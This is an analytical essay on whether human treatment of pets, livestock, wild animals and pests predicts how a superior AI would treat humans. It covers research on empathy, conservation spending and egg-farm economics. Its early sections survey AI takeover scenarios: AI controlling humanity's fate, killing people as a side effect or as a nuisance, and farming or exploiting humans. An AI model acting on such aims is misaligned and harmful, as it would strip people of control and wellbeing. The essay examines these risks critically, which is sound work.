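# What human treatment of livestock, pets, wild animals and pests suggests about living beside superior AI

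## Why human treatment of animals is used as evidence about AI

Humans decide how a great many other animals live and die, and they treat different species very differently. A single household may pay a vet to operate on an old dog, eat a chicken that lived for about six weeks, and put down poison for rats. People who write about artificial intelligence have drawn on this record for more than fifty years, because it offers a real case of one kind of being holding far more power than others. The comparison raises the question of which animals' fate humans would share if AI came to hold similar power over them.

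Superior AI means AI that exceeds humans in nearly every ability that confers power. Such an AI would be the stronger party because it could decide the fate of humans, the weaker party, who could not prevent it. Researchers disagree about how soon this could happen. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) introduces a debate between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo on whether a burst of AI progress will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil puts the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. They also disagree about how well AIs that far exceed humans in numbers and cognitive power would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

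In *Homo Deus*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari gave the usual reason for comparing AI's treatment of humans with humans' treatment of animals. The parallel is imperfect, but people can observe it rather than imagine it. In "Planet of the Apps" (2016), a Financial Times review of the book, the reviewer asked whether computers that process data better than humans will treat humans "tomorrow as we treat chickens today". Other writers have used other animals in the comparison.

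### Pets, gorillas, chickens and ants

The best-known early version is about pets. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970) quotes Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, as saying of computers, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." The article, which ran in Life on 20 November 1970, was about a wheeled robot that the journalist Brad Darrach had gone to see at the Stanford Research Institute. Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person within three to eight years. In Darrach's account, the worry was dependence. Computers would come to run economies and nuclear defences, and switching one off would be like cutting off a country's food supply. Minsky said that once computers had control, people might never get it back, and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it.

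No such machine had appeared by 1978, but people remembered the remark about pets. Minsky had made a similar point in 1966 without mentioning animals. In a passage that Scientific American has reprinted, he wrote that the presence of "intellectually superior beings" would utterly change what people did and hoped for, whether or not they kept control. The remark about pets added a specific outcome for people, and a fairly good one compared with other such forecasts.

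The philosopher Nick Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* (2014) with a fable, with no humans in it, about sparrows who set out to find an owl chick and raise it as their servant, and put off the problem of taming it. Bostrom leaves the ending open, and the moral is that the sparrows should learn to tame owls before bringing one home. Bostrom's direct arguments cover more varied routes to disaster, which Sparrow (2023) summarises in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, a paper arguing that even a kind owner is still a master. An AI's goals might change so that it sees people as a threat or a nuisance. Or people might fail to foresee where the goals they gave it would lead, as with an imagined AI that makes paperclips and uses humans as raw material.

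In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy beside machines much more intelligent than they are, given that gorillas did not keep theirs beside humans. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, made much the same argument with chimpanzees on the podcast Clearer Thinking. He said that humans, unlike chimps, go to the moon, and that humans control the planet because intelligence lets them get what they want. Both comparisons are about who has control, and they leave fairly open what the stronger party does with it.

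Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies current AI, told interviewer Steven Bartlett in The Diary Of CEO's *Godfather of AI* (2025) that anyone who wants to know what life is like when you are not the apex intelligence should "ask a chicken". Hinton had just said that nobody could stop a superintelligence from getting rid of people if it wanted to. Chickens are an odd example of that danger, because people keep billions of them alive at any one time. The comparison is more relevant to the quality of life people would have beside a superior AI.

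Bartlett answered by comparing people to a French bulldog that has no idea where its owner goes in the morning, and Hinton agreed that the gap would be like that. Hinton then brought up a mother and her baby, as the only example we have of the less intelligent side being in control, and a tiger cub that had better never want to kill its keeper. The comparisons in this short exchange point in different directions. Hinton seems to have held on to the one with the mother. Zhao (2025), introducing an interview from that December, describes his proposal as a future with AI built on care rather than dominance.

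Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, revived the comparison in several interviews in 2026. *What If AI Treats Us Like We Treat Animals?*, an article by the campaign group Rise for Animals, quotes him in one interview as describing AI "treating humans like we treat any other animal", with the excuse that it is nothing personal. One of the news anchors supplied the example of ants, saying that she poisons them in her kitchen without hating them.

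The ant does not fit Soares's argument very well, because the anchor notices the ant and wants it gone. Soares said on Clearer Thinking that if AIs do not care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". A bird nesting in a field when the plough arrives is a closer match. According to *Cómo la superinteligencia podría destruir el planeta* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet RT on Soares's interview with Tucker Carlson, automated factories would build robots and data centres and consume the planet's resources. This process might even favour a hotter Earth, since a hotter planet sheds more heat and the computers would produce a lot of it.

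Rise for Animals itself uses the example of farmed animals to suggest that extinction may be less frightening than "human farming", in which AI breeds, holds and slaughters people for what they yield.

The forecast depends on which animal is chosen for the comparison: pets live comfortably but only as long as their owners allow it, gorillas lose control over their future, farmed chickens multiply in poor conditions, and ants are poisoned. Only Russell gives much of a reason for his choice, the gorilla, whose ancestors gave rise to the line that produced humans, as humans are now producing AI. That similarity concerns how a stronger party arises and provides little evidence about how it would behave.

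### Three predictors and three outcomes

It is better to ask why the same people treat a dog, a hen and a rat so differently, rather than pick one species for comparison. If some feature of the animal or its situation predicts how people treat it, the next question is whether humans living beside AI would have that feature.

Three candidates come up repeatedly. Usefulness is what the stronger party gains from using the weaker one, such as food, labour, data or company. Emotional appeal is how far an animal's looks, behaviour or likeness to humans draws sympathy, and the baby's cry in Hinton's example is a very clear case. Interference is how much an animal hinders human aims when it eats crops, kills livestock or spreads disease. Bostrom's routes to disaster fit this scheme quite well, since humans who were a threat or a nuisance would interfere with an AI's aims, and humans used as raw material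 would be useful to it.

The outcomes also fall into three types. In care, the stronger party uses resources to keep the weaker one alive and well, at least partly for the weaker one's own sake. In exploitation, the stronger party keeps the weaker one for what it yields and sets its living conditions accordingly. In elimination, the stronger party removes the weaker one, either from one place or altogether. Elimination can be deliberate, as with the kitchen ants, or it can result from side-effect harm, which is harm from activity not aimed at the animals.

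Care and exploitation can look alike from outside, since pets and dairy cows both get veterinary treatment. A rough test is what happens when the animal is no longer useful. Many owners keep feeding a dog that is too old to do anything, but very few farmers keep feeding a hen that has stopped laying.

A reasonable first hypothesis is that people care for appealing animals, exploit useful ones and eliminate those that interfere with them, but easy examples strain it. Honeybees are useful, and people mostly respond by giving them hives and protecting them from disease. Wolves look very much like dogs, but people exterminated them across large parts of Europe and North America. The same rabbit could be a pet in one house, dinner in the next and a pest in the field outside. People neither love, use nor resent most deep-sea animals, and mostly leave them alone until they want something from the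 place where the animals live. Appeal, usefulness and interference are of little help in predicting how such animals will be treated, which depends on whether the stronger party's projects reach them.

### When an analogy counts as evidence

An argument from analogy has roughly this form: two cases share some features, one of them had a certain outcome, so the other will probably have it too. The inference is only as good as the link between the shared features and the outcome. Toxicologists who feed a compound to rats learn something about people if both species break it down in the same way. But if the harm comes from an enzyme that only rats have, the results don't apply to people, however much else the two species have in common.

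An animal case supports a prediction about AI only if whatever caused the outcome is also present in the AI case and nothing else there would prevent the same outcome. People poison rats because rats spoil food and carry disease, and because poison is cheap. That is evidence about AI to the extent that humans would get in the way of an AI's aims and killing them would be the easy way to stop that. People farm chickens because chickens turn grain into meat at a price few substitutes can match. The farming comparison therefore holds only if humans could supply something that a superior AI could not get more easily elsewhere, and Rise for Animals does not say what that would be. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, has raised a similar objection to comparisons with ants, which, unlike humans, cannot bargain.

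The intelligence gap between people and dogs is similar to the gap between people and pigs, yet most dogs in rich countries live in houses and most pigs live in sheds. So although the gap helps explain why humans get to decide how these animals live, it cannot explain why they treat them so differently. Russell's and Leahy's comparisons are stronger because they rely mainly on humans' power to decide. Minsky's comparison to pets and Hinton's to a chicken need some further cause to explain how the animals are treated.

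Hinton does give a cause in the case of the mother and baby. Evolution shaped their relationship, through hormones among other things, so that the mother cannot bear the crying. Nobody has yet shown how to build an equivalent into a machine, and Hinton thinks it is unclear whether anyone can. Soares also gives a cause, which is indifference combined with a large appetite for resources. Human expansion has often killed animals through that combination, but this does not show whether superior AI would be indifferent.

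Rise for Animals suggests that human treatment of animals could be one of the causes of how AI behaves, as well as a parallel to it. Human writing is full of the idea that lesser minds are there to be used, and AI trained on that writing may pick up the idea and apply it to humans. The group offers little evidence for this, but researchers can test it on existing models, which is not true of most of the comparisons above.

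Two problems remain however carefully anyone picks the causes. One is that the sample contains a single stronger party. Suppose the outcome depends on the traits and situation of the weaker party, *a*, and on the traits of the stronger party, *s*, so that

outcome = f(*a*, *s*).

In the evidence from human treatment of animals, the stronger party is always human. Comparing many species can show how treatment varies with the weaker party, for instance whether people are gentler with animals that have large eyes. But predicting how AI will treat humans also requires knowing how treatment varies with the stronger party. It is like studying a thousand employees of one boss to predict how a different boss will behave. Humans eat, raise helpless young and get attached to things with faces, and because these traits are present in every case, the record cannot show how much they affect the outcome.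 Adding owls and wolves to the sample would bring in other stronger parties, but only in a weak sense, since an owl cannot decide whether sparrows continue to exist.

The other problem is that the cases are not independent. The same countries moved pigs, turkeys and broiler chickens into intensive farms in the same decades, under similar laws and for the same shoppers, so they are closer to one example of how people treat useful animals than to three. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after Francis Galton, who objected in 1889 that societies with the same custom may have copied it from one another.

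Correlation between cases can greatly reduce the information they provide, so long lists of species deserve less weight than they seem to. If *n* cases have an average correlation of *r* with each other, they estimate an average about as precisely as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent cases would. For example, a hundred species with an illustrative correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

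Some comparisons suffer less from this than others. A cow in much of India and a cow in Texas are nearly the same animal, but the people around them differ in religion, law and diet, so a difference in treatment must come mostly from the human side. The same is true of wolves and whales, whose fortunes changed within a few decades. Whales stayed the same while prices, substitutes and beliefs changed. Cases like these also help a little with the single-stronger-party problem, because a whaler in 1950 and a whale-watcher in 2000 wanted quite different things from the same animal, although both were human.

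## What makes people care about an animal

For people to look after an animal because it appeals to them, they must feel something for it, and feel it strongly enough to give something up. Psychologists have mostly studied the feeling, by showing people photographs of animals and asking questions about them. Economists and ecologists have added up what governments and charities spend on each species. The feelings are fairly predictable, but they explain only part of the spending.

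### Likeness and cuteness

People may sympathise most with the animals that resemble them. Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre (2019) tested this idea in *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time*, using photographs of 52 species, from chimpanzees and humans to ticks, oaks and a fungus. About 3,500 people took part online, and the analysis covered 2,347 European adults who had answered consistently. Each saw 22 pairs of photographs. Some chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better (empathy), and others chose the one they would save if both were in danger of death (compassion).

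A species' score was the share of its pairings in which raters picked it. Empathy scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.12 and were lower the longer ago a species' lineage had split from the human one. The decline stopped at about 611 million years (95% confidence interval 518 to 703 million), roughly where the jawed vertebrates end. Compassion levelled off at about 565 million years, and the two scores correlated at 0.87. The raters' empathy showed no sharp break between humans and other animals, or between vertebrates and everything else, where many moral and legal codes draw a line.

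Miralles and colleagues think that raters were reacting to the visible features they share with an animal, and that relatedness is a rough measure of how many they share. Some of the low scores support this. Scallops and other bivalves, along with starfish, sea urchins and their relatives, lack a recognisable head and front end. They scored about as low on empathy as jellyfish, fungi and plants, although they are much more closely related to humans.

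There were exceptions when lives were at stake. Raters were much less willing to save the tick than its relatives, apparently because it is a parasite. But they were fairly willing to save the great white shark, which is also dangerous, and surprisingly willing to save the oak. *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species* (Ragusa, 2025), a review of earlier research, adds that octopuses and parrots attract more concern than their distance from humans would predict, and that rats, bats and hyenas attract less.

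Relatedness therefore explains why people feel more for a chimpanzee than for a clam, but not why a household loves its dog, eats pork and poisons rats. Dogs and pigs are equally distant relatives of humans, and rats are closer than either. Miralles and colleagues excluded domestic species and young animals because selective breeding and juvenile looks might have distorted the scores.

Among animals equally related to humans, looks may matter more to how much people care. In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz described features that human babies share with the young of many species: a large rounded head, big eyes, chubby cheeks and a small nose. People tend to find animals with these features cute and to want to look after them. Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, compared cuteness with several rival predictors of how much people care about an animal. They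 asked 509 Portuguese internet users to each rate 12 animals, drawn at random from 120 photographs, on scales from 1 to 7 for cuteness, edibility, dangerousness, likeness to humans, capacity to think and other qualities. Participants also rated how much they wished to care for or protect each animal, and how acceptable it would be to kill it for human consumption.

Cuteness was by far the best predictor of the wish to protect an animal. With the other predictors held constant, a rise of one standard deviation in cuteness went with a rise of 0.60 standard deviations in the wish to protect (a standardised regression coefficient, or beta, of 0.60). Edibility was the best predictor of accepting an animal's killing, with a beta of 0.81. Capacity to feel only weakly predicted both outcomes. Capacity to think, likeness to humans and dangerousness had no statistically significant effect once the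 other ratings were in the model.

The regressions by Possidónio and colleagues do not directly show that cuter animals get more sympathy, because they compare people rather than animals. The reported degrees of freedom are 7 and 501, which implies 509 observations (501 plus the 7 predictors plus one), one per rater. A comparison of the 120 animals would have had 112 degrees of freedom in place of the 501.

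This matters because any single rating depends on both the person and the animal. The cuteness that person *i* sees in animal *j* is roughly

rating = *m* + *p*ᵢ + *q*ⱼ + error,

where *m* is the overall average, *p*ᵢ is how cute that person finds animals in general, and *q*ⱼ is how cute people in general find that animal. Averaging a person's 12 ratings removes most of the difference between animals and leaves mainly *p*ᵢ. The betas therefore show mostly that people who find animals cute also want to protect them. That could be true even if nobody preferred a koala to a cockroach.

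The same researchers published average ratings for 12 groups of animals, which do allow a comparison between animals. The table shows seven of the groups.

| Group | Cuteness | Capacity to think | Edibility | Acceptable to kill for consumption | Wish to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 5.50 | 5.26 | 2.71 | 2.38 | 5.34 |
| Birds | 4.62 | 4.37 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 4.65 |
| Fish | 3.80 | 3.46 | 4.20 | 3.83 | 4.07 |
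| Amphibians | 2.94 | 3.08 | 1.85 | 2.09 | 3.20 |
| Insects | 2.72 | 2.95 | 1.82 | 2.38 | 3.00 |
| Bivalves | 2.30 | 2.17 | 4.38 | 4.39 | 2.89 |
| Arachnids | 2.01 | 3.10 | 1.93 | 2.52 | 2.44 |

Across all 12 groups, average cuteness correlates with the wish to protect at 0.99, and average edibility correlates with acceptance of killing at 0.95. The conclusion about cuteness therefore probably holds for animals as well as for people. But these averages can't show that cuteness is the cause, because mammals scored highest not only for cuteness but also for familiarity, likeness to humans and both kinds of mental capacity, and there are too few groups to separate these factors.

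The result for killing is less impressive than it looks because the question was about killing for human consumption. Raters who considered an animal inedible had little reason to approve. That is presumably why insects and mammals have the same score, 2.38, even though people would surely mind shooting a koala more than swatting a mosquito. Whether an animal is edible and whether it is acceptable to kill it for consumption are nearly the same question, so the beta of 0.81 between them is little evidence of how people feel about killing pests or about animals that die by accident.

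Cuteness did not make animals seem less edible either (the correlation across raters was −0.03). In earlier experiments, the psychologist Jared Piazza and colleagues found that pictures of baby farm animals reduced people's appetite for meat, especially among women. Possidónio and colleagues suggest that this effect may be limited to farmed species. Either way, people can evidently have a strong wish to protect animals and still eat them.

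### How eating animals changes what people think of them

Of the Portuguese raters, 93% ate meat or fish, yet on average they rated their wish to protect the animals above the middle of the scale. Psychologists call caring about animals while also eating them the meat paradox. It should cause some discomfort, which people can relieve by giving up meat or by deciding that the animals they eat have limited minds and can't suffer much.

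In the second solution, eating an animal may lower its perceived mind, which is how much capacity to think and feel people attribute to it. People may think chickens are stupid partly because they eat them. Most people would assume only the reverse, that thinking chickens are stupid makes people more willing to eat them.

People tend to be less willing to eat animals that they think have more mental capacity. Brock Bastian and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this in 2012, using two samples of about 70 people each. *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food* (Jacobs, Wang and colleagues, 2024) repeated the work with 959 meat eaters recruited online in the United States. Each participant rated 8 animals from a list of 32 on ten mental capacities, such as pain, memory and planning, and said whether they would eat each one. The correlation between perceived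 mental capacity and willingness to eat the animal was −0.45 across the 32 species, compared with −0.42 in the original study. With only 32 animals, the estimate is rough, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.69 to −0.12.

A correlation like this doesn't show which thing causes the other, so the other half of the study was an experiment. Participants saw pictures of a cow and a lamb. They read that one of the animals, chosen at random, would go to slaughter and end up in supermarkets as meat, and that the other would move to other paddocks and spend its time eating grass. Participants then rated each animal on 15 mental capacities, giving the one destined for slaughter an average of 4.66 out of 7 and the grazing one 4.81.

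The effect is real but small. Jacobs and colleagues report *d* = 0.30, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation across people. The difference is only about 0.15 standard deviations of the ratings themselves. But reading one sentence about a lamb is a much weaker treatment than eating lamb for forty years, so a small effect is roughly what one would expect from the theory.

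The experiment shows that people can attribute less mind to an animal because it is used, but not why. If the motive is to feel better about eating the animal, vegetarians should not do this, but Jacobs and colleagues deliberately recruited no vegetarians. Some evidence comes from an older study by Michał Bilewicz and colleagues, described by Possidónio and colleagues, which found that people attributed fewer complex emotions to pigs than to dogs, but only if they ate meat. In the Portuguese sample, vegetarians and vegans rated animals' capacity to feel at 5.63, against 4.72 among people who ate meat without restriction. That comparison is weaker because it included only 35 vegetarians and vegans, and because people who already believe that animals feel a lot are more likely to stop eating them.

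Possidónio and colleagues found almost no link between edibility and perceived mind in their data, which seems to contradict all this. They attributed this to low variation in edibility, since raters considered 70% of the animals more or less inedible. Jacobs and colleagues blame an excess of mammals and birds among the photographs, although 20 of their own 32 animals were mammals.

Most of the disagreement disappears when both studies are analysed in the same way. Possidónio and colleagues compared raters and found correlations of −0.05 for capacity to feel and −0.07 for capacity to think. When Jacobs and colleagues compared raters instead of animals, their correlation shrank from −0.45 to −0.06. How highly a person rates animals' minds in general is nearly unrelated to how many kinds of animal that person would eat, even though each person rates the minds of edible animals lower.

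The choice of animals probably matters too. Across the 12 Portuguese group averages, the correlation between edibility and capacity to think is also about −0.06. This is probably because the groups include spiders and earthworms, which people don't want to eat but also think have little mind. So the link between being food and seeming mindless is clearest among animals that people could plausibly eat, and doesn't hold for animals in general.

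Usefulness and perceived mind are not independent predictors of how much people care about an animal. If using an animal lowers people's opinion of its mind, a study that controls for perceived mind will understate the effect of usefulness. This also weakens the hope that humans could protect themselves from a superior AI by showing it how much they think and feel, since pigs have long shown signs of thought and feeling and people still use them. But people play down an animal's mind because they feel uncomfortable about using it. An AI that felt no discomfort about using people would have no reason to deceive itself about their minds, and could use them while knowing accurately what they felt.

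The same ranking of animals appears in ordinary language. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) searched billions of words from books, films, conversations and websites for speciesism, which means giving a being's interests less weight because of its species. They used word embeddings, which turn each word into a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They measured whether the words for each kind of animal were closer to words of concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", or to words of indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect".

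Words for humans were 0.58 standard deviations closer to concern than words for food animals were. The gap between humans and companion animals (dogs, cats and horses) was only 0.26 and not statistically significant. On a second measure, which contrasted words like "precious" with words like "worthless", humans scored higher than companion animals, and companion animals scored much higher than food animals.

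Food animals were unexpectedly closer to words of concern than appealing wild animals such as dolphins and bears were. This may be because the word list includes "care", "help" and "aid", and people look after sheep and calves in ways that they don't look after dolphins. Measuring how close words are doesn't distinguish a farmer's care from a pet owner's. Leach and colleagues don't claim that such language shapes how people think, and it may only reflect what people already believe. Still, AI models learn from these kinds of text, so the finding gives some support to Rise for Animals' worry that AI could pick up a ranking of lesser minds from human writing.

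### Whether sympathy affects spending

Conservation budgets are a harder test of how much people care about an animal than ratings of photographs, because they involve spending money. *Patterns of Behavior in Endangered Species Preservation* (Metrick and Weitzman, 1996) examined how the US government decided which endangered species to protect and how much to spend on each. What the paper called visceral criteria, such as a species' physical size and whether people consider it a "higher form of life", influenced these decisions much more than scientific criteria, such as how endangered or unusual the species was.

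Their data covered only vertebrates and only the first years of reported spending. Moore, Stokes and colleagues later repeated the exercise for 1993 to 2016 in *Noah's Ark in a Warming World*, adding plants and invertebrates. Vertebrates received much more money. Among species with similar threat levels, ranges and other characteristics, a protected invertebrate species received less than a fifth of what an amphibian species received in a year, and a plant species received about a sixth.

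Moore and colleagues found no significant differences in spending among vertebrates, so the preference for "higher" animals looks weaker than it did in 1996. It may still exist, though. Their central estimate is that birds receive more than twice as much as amphibians, but the margin of error is wide enough to include no difference. Fame had hardly any effect. When a species' scientific name appeared more often in English-language books, spending typically changed by about half a percent, or $200 a year for the median species.

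The species at the top of the list are fish, which would not lead a ranking by cuteness. Chinook salmon received $4.5 billion over the period, or 18% of the total, and steelhead, a trout that migrates to the sea, received 14%. Together with coho, sockeye and chum salmon, these fish received about 39% of the total. The bald eagle, the national bird, received less than a tenth as much as Chinook salmon, and the grizzly bear received even less.

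Moore and colleagues point out that salmon are unusual among endangered species in having great commercial and recreational value. People pay to save these fish partly so they can keep catching them. This is hard to classify as care by the rough test of what happens when an animal stops being useful. Moore and colleagues could not include salmon in their statistical model because data on the fishes' ranges were missing, so the model describes how money was divided among endangered species without the clearest case of usefulness.

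Budgets also depend on what protection costs. Species whose protection conflicted with economic development received about 30% more money than similar species without such a conflict. This may be because saving a species is more expensive when somebody wants to build on its habitat, so higher spending doesn't necessarily mean that people care more about the species. Salmon need rivers that people also want to dam, which may explain some of the billions spent on them.

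The bias towards vertebrates extends beyond the United States. *Limited and biased global conservation funding means most threatened species remain unsupported* (Guenard, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,566 conservation projects from 1992 to 2016, worth about $1.96 billion. According to Down To Earth's *Wildlife conservation funds biased against smaller species*, 82.9% of the money went to vertebrates, while plants and invertebrates received 6.6% each. Large mammals make up about a third of mammals but received 86% of the funding for mammals. Amphibians received less than 3% of the total funding, although they account for about a quarter of threatened vertebrate species.

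Conservation funding did not closely follow need. Only about 6% of threatened species received any support, while 29% of the money went to species of "least concern", the category with the lowest extinction risk on the international Red List. *Who Gets the Lion's Share?* (2025), the University of Hong Kong's summary of the research, adds that seven species of marine turtle received 87% of the funding for reptiles, although more than a thousand species of lizards and snakes are threatened.

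The study behind these percentages did not count the protection of habitats, as Inmaculada Álvarez-Manzaneda, an ecologist at the University of Granada, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Conservation efforts focus on a few popular species* (2025). A nature reserve can save beetles that no one has raised money for. The study's total also seems too small, since the US government and states reported spending more than twice as much on Chinook salmon alone over nearly the same years. The sample must therefore miss a large part of government spending, and that part may be less devoted to elephants and turtles.

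It is harder to establish whether popularity causes any of this. *Towards a taxonomically unbiased European Union biodiversity strategy for 2030* (Mammola, Riccardi and colleagues, 2020) examined 835 animal projects in the EU's LIFE programme. Vertebrates received €970 million and invertebrates €150 million. Europe has around 1,800 known vertebrate species and 130,300 known invertebrate species, so vertebrates received 468 times as much money per species. Species that people searched for more often on Google had more projects, while extinction risk and body size had no significant effect. *Biocultural aspects of species extinctions* cites a similar finding by Bellon for the United States, where popularity on the internet affected funding more than the government's own priority ranking did.

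Those results conflict with the tiny effect of fame that Moore and colleagues found. One difference is that people search online for animals they have recently heard about, while books also reflect long scholarly interest. Timing could matter more, because the European study used searches from 2010 to 2019 to explain projects that began as early as 1992. A project to bring back the lynx puts the lynx in the news, which leads people to look it up, so some of the popularity may be a result of the funding. Moore and colleagues used mentions from the preceding years, which makes this problem less likely. Popularity probably attracts some money, but the European figures may well exaggerate how much.

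The preference for vertebrates over invertebrates is the best-supported finding, since it appears in American, European and international data and matches what people say about photographs of animals. Sympathy is less useful for predicting which vertebrates get funding, because commercial value and the cost of protection also matter.

Animals that are neither appealing nor useful can disappear almost unnoticed. The Java stingaree was a small, plain ray that lived in shallow water off Indonesia. Scientists had described it by 1864, and the Red List had classed it as critically endangered since 2006. According to *Too threatened to try*, a study of research on rays and skates, it received very little scientific attention before it became the first marine fish known to have gone extinct because of human activity.

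## How competition industrialized farming although farmers cared about their animals

Farmers pay for any kindness to their animals out of their own income, so sympathy costs them more than it costs taxpayers and donors. They also control the living conditions of far more animals. People killed about 87.9 billion land animals for food in 2024, according to Faunalytics' *Global Animal Slaughter Statistics & Charts*, which uses United Nations data. That was 1.85% more than in 2023, while the human population grew by 0.87%. Most of the animals were chickens. Ducks came second at 4.2 billion, more than pigs, sheep and cows combined.

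Official statistics record fish by weight, so researchers have to estimate their numbers. One group, Fishcount, estimates that fish farms killed 130 billion fish in 2022, with a range of 86 to 180 billion. It also estimates that 1.1 to 2.2 trillion wild fish were caught each year between 2000 and 2019.

"Factory farm" has no agreed definition. American estimates start from official thresholds for farms that confine animals for at least 45 days a year. A medium-sized chicken operation, for example, has between 37,500 and 124,999 birds. Our World in Data's *How many animals are factory-farmed?* (2023) estimates that factory farms hold 99% of livestock in the United States and 74% of farmed land animals worldwide, or about 23 billion at any one time. Annual slaughter is much higher because most chickens live for less than two months. The global figure is far less certain than the American one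 because it relies partly on assumptions from an institute that did not clearly document its methods.

Anthis's *US Factory Farming Estimates* puts the share of American livestock in factory farms at over 99.9% for chickens raised for meat, 98.6% for pigs, 98.3% for laying hens and 74.9% for cows. Cattle can feed themselves on grass, which probably makes confining them less profitable.

### The treadmill

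In the 1950s the economist Willard Cochrane tried to explain why farmers kept adopting methods that ended up lowering their incomes. Levins (2001), in *An Essay on Farm Income*, summarises Cochrane's theory, which compares farmers to people on a treadmill. Applied to cages for laying hens, it works like this:

1. All farms keep hens without cages, and competition holds the price of eggs close to the cost of producing them.
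2. A few farmers install cages, which lower the cost of each egg. They still sell at the old price and keep the difference.
3. Other farmers see the profits and install cages too. Production rises, and the price falls towards the cost of a caged egg.
4. Farmers without cages are now selling eggs for less than they cost to produce. They can install cages, find customers who will pay extra, or go out of business.

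A farm that sells *q* dozen eggs a year at price *P* and cost *c* per dozen earns

profit = (*P* − *c*) × *q*.

If cages save *d* per dozen eggs, the first farmers to use them each gain *d* × *q* a year, where *q* is a farm's annual sales in dozens. Once the price has fallen by *d*, a farm of the same size without cages earns *d* × *q* a year less than before. The farmers with cages are then no better off than before anyone had them, although eggs are cheaper.

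None of these steps requires farmers to dislike hens. A farmer who cares about them can accept a lower income for a while, but cannot sell below cost forever, and the farmers who expand are the ones with profits to invest. The farmers most willing to use the cheapest method therefore set the price for everyone else. Levins describes a similar process in the market for farmland. In his example, an acre of corn leaves $100 for the farmer and landlord to share. Farmers bid up the rent until one offers $80 and agrees to live on the remaining $20, even though most of the bidders wanted to keep more.

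The theory assumes that buyers do not distinguish between the two kinds of egg, that no law applies to all the farms, and that farmers act separately. If any of these assumptions is false, a farmer's sympathy is more likely to affect how the hens live.

### What it costs to refuse cages

In *Effects of housing system on the costs of commercial egg production*, Matthews and Sumner (2015) measured costs in three kinds of hen house on one commercial farm. The conventional cages gave each hen 516 square centimetres, less than a sheet of A4 paper. The enriched cages gave each hen about 750 square centimetres, plus perches and nest space. The third house was a cage-free aviary with perches and nests, where the hens could move around. The farm used the same breed and the same accounts throughout, and the researchers followed two flocks.

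The table shows their costs, including 10% a year for interest and depreciation on the buildings and equipment. The last row is based on the treadmill theory, with the price assumed to have fallen to $0.670 a dozen, the full cost of conventional caged eggs.

| | Conventional cages | Enriched cages | Cage-free aviary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity (hens) | 199,680 | 46,800 | 50,000 |
| Hens lost by the end of the cycle | 4.8% | 5.2% | 13.3% |
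| Operating cost per dozen | $0.612 | $0.636 | $0.751 |
| Capital cost per dozen | $0.058 | $0.120 | $0.162 |
| Total cost per dozen | $0.670 | $0.756 | $0.913 |
| Dozens per year | 5,079,500 | 1,243,500 | 1,212,900 |
| Yearly result at $0.670 a dozen | $0 | −$107,000 | −$295,000 |

A farmer with the aviary would lose about $295,000 a year on a house that cost $1.96 million. About $98,000 of that is an operating loss, which the farmer would have to cover even with no debt on the building. For the farmer with enriched cages, $0.670 would still cover the feed, labour and young hens. That farmer could carry on until the house needed replacing, but would then have no reason to build another like it. The first farmer to build the conventional house, while eggs still sold for $0.913, would earn an extra $1.2 million a year.

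These figures probably exaggerate the effect of the cages. The conventional house had four times as many hens as the others, so its managers spent less time per hen. The aviary's yearly loss also falls to about $232,000 if the assumed interest rate is 5% instead of 10%.

Newer estimates of the cost gap are mostly smaller. The Humane League, which campaigns against cages, puts it at 19 cents a dozen. Egg producers surveyed for *The Transition to Cage-Free Eggs* (Caputo, Lusk and colleagues, 2023) expected cage-free costs to be at least 8% to 19% higher, depending on the type of expense. The egg industry, which had little reason to understate the costs, helped pay for that research. But even a gap of 10 cents a dozen would cost the aviary farmer about $121,000 a year.

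In practice, egg prices swing well above and below the cost of production. *Declining Egg Prices Squeeze Farmers* (Nelson, 2026) reports that a dozen conventional American eggs cost about 79 cents to produce in April 2026, while Midwestern farmers received 35 cents. By early May they received 25 cents, compared with $3.44 a year earlier, when bird flu had reduced the supply. Farmers with high costs can survive a year like 2025, but those with the highest costs are likely to give up first in a year like 2026. Nelson warns that smaller farms are the most exposed. Competition therefore probably drives farms out in bursts, during bad years.

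American egg production is now concentrated in very few companies. *Egg producer attitudes and expectations regarding the transition to cage-free production* (Caputo, Staples and colleagues, 2023) reports that the five largest companies each have more than 10 million hens, and the 40 largest each have more than a million. It also cites a survey of Belgian egg farmers in which the largest farm had 181,000 hens.

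The longer history of American farming mostly fits the theory. In *American Agriculture in the Twentieth Century*, Gardner (2006) describes output rising sevenfold over the century with a third of the labour, while real consumer prices for farm products halved and the number of farms fell. But Gardner also found that the farms still operating in 2000 were much richer than those of any earlier period, which a pure treadmill would not produce. Tractors, fertiliser and better breeds also contributed to these changes, so we cannot tell from the totals how much was due to confining animals.

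### What farmers feel about their animals

There is less evidence about farmers' feelings than about their costs. The sociologist Rhoda Wilkie interviewed people who work with livestock in north-east Scotland for her book *Livestock/Deadstock* (2010). Many were attached to some of their animals. People who bred animals or kept a few as a hobby tended to know them as individuals, while those who fattened large numbers for slaughter kept more distance.

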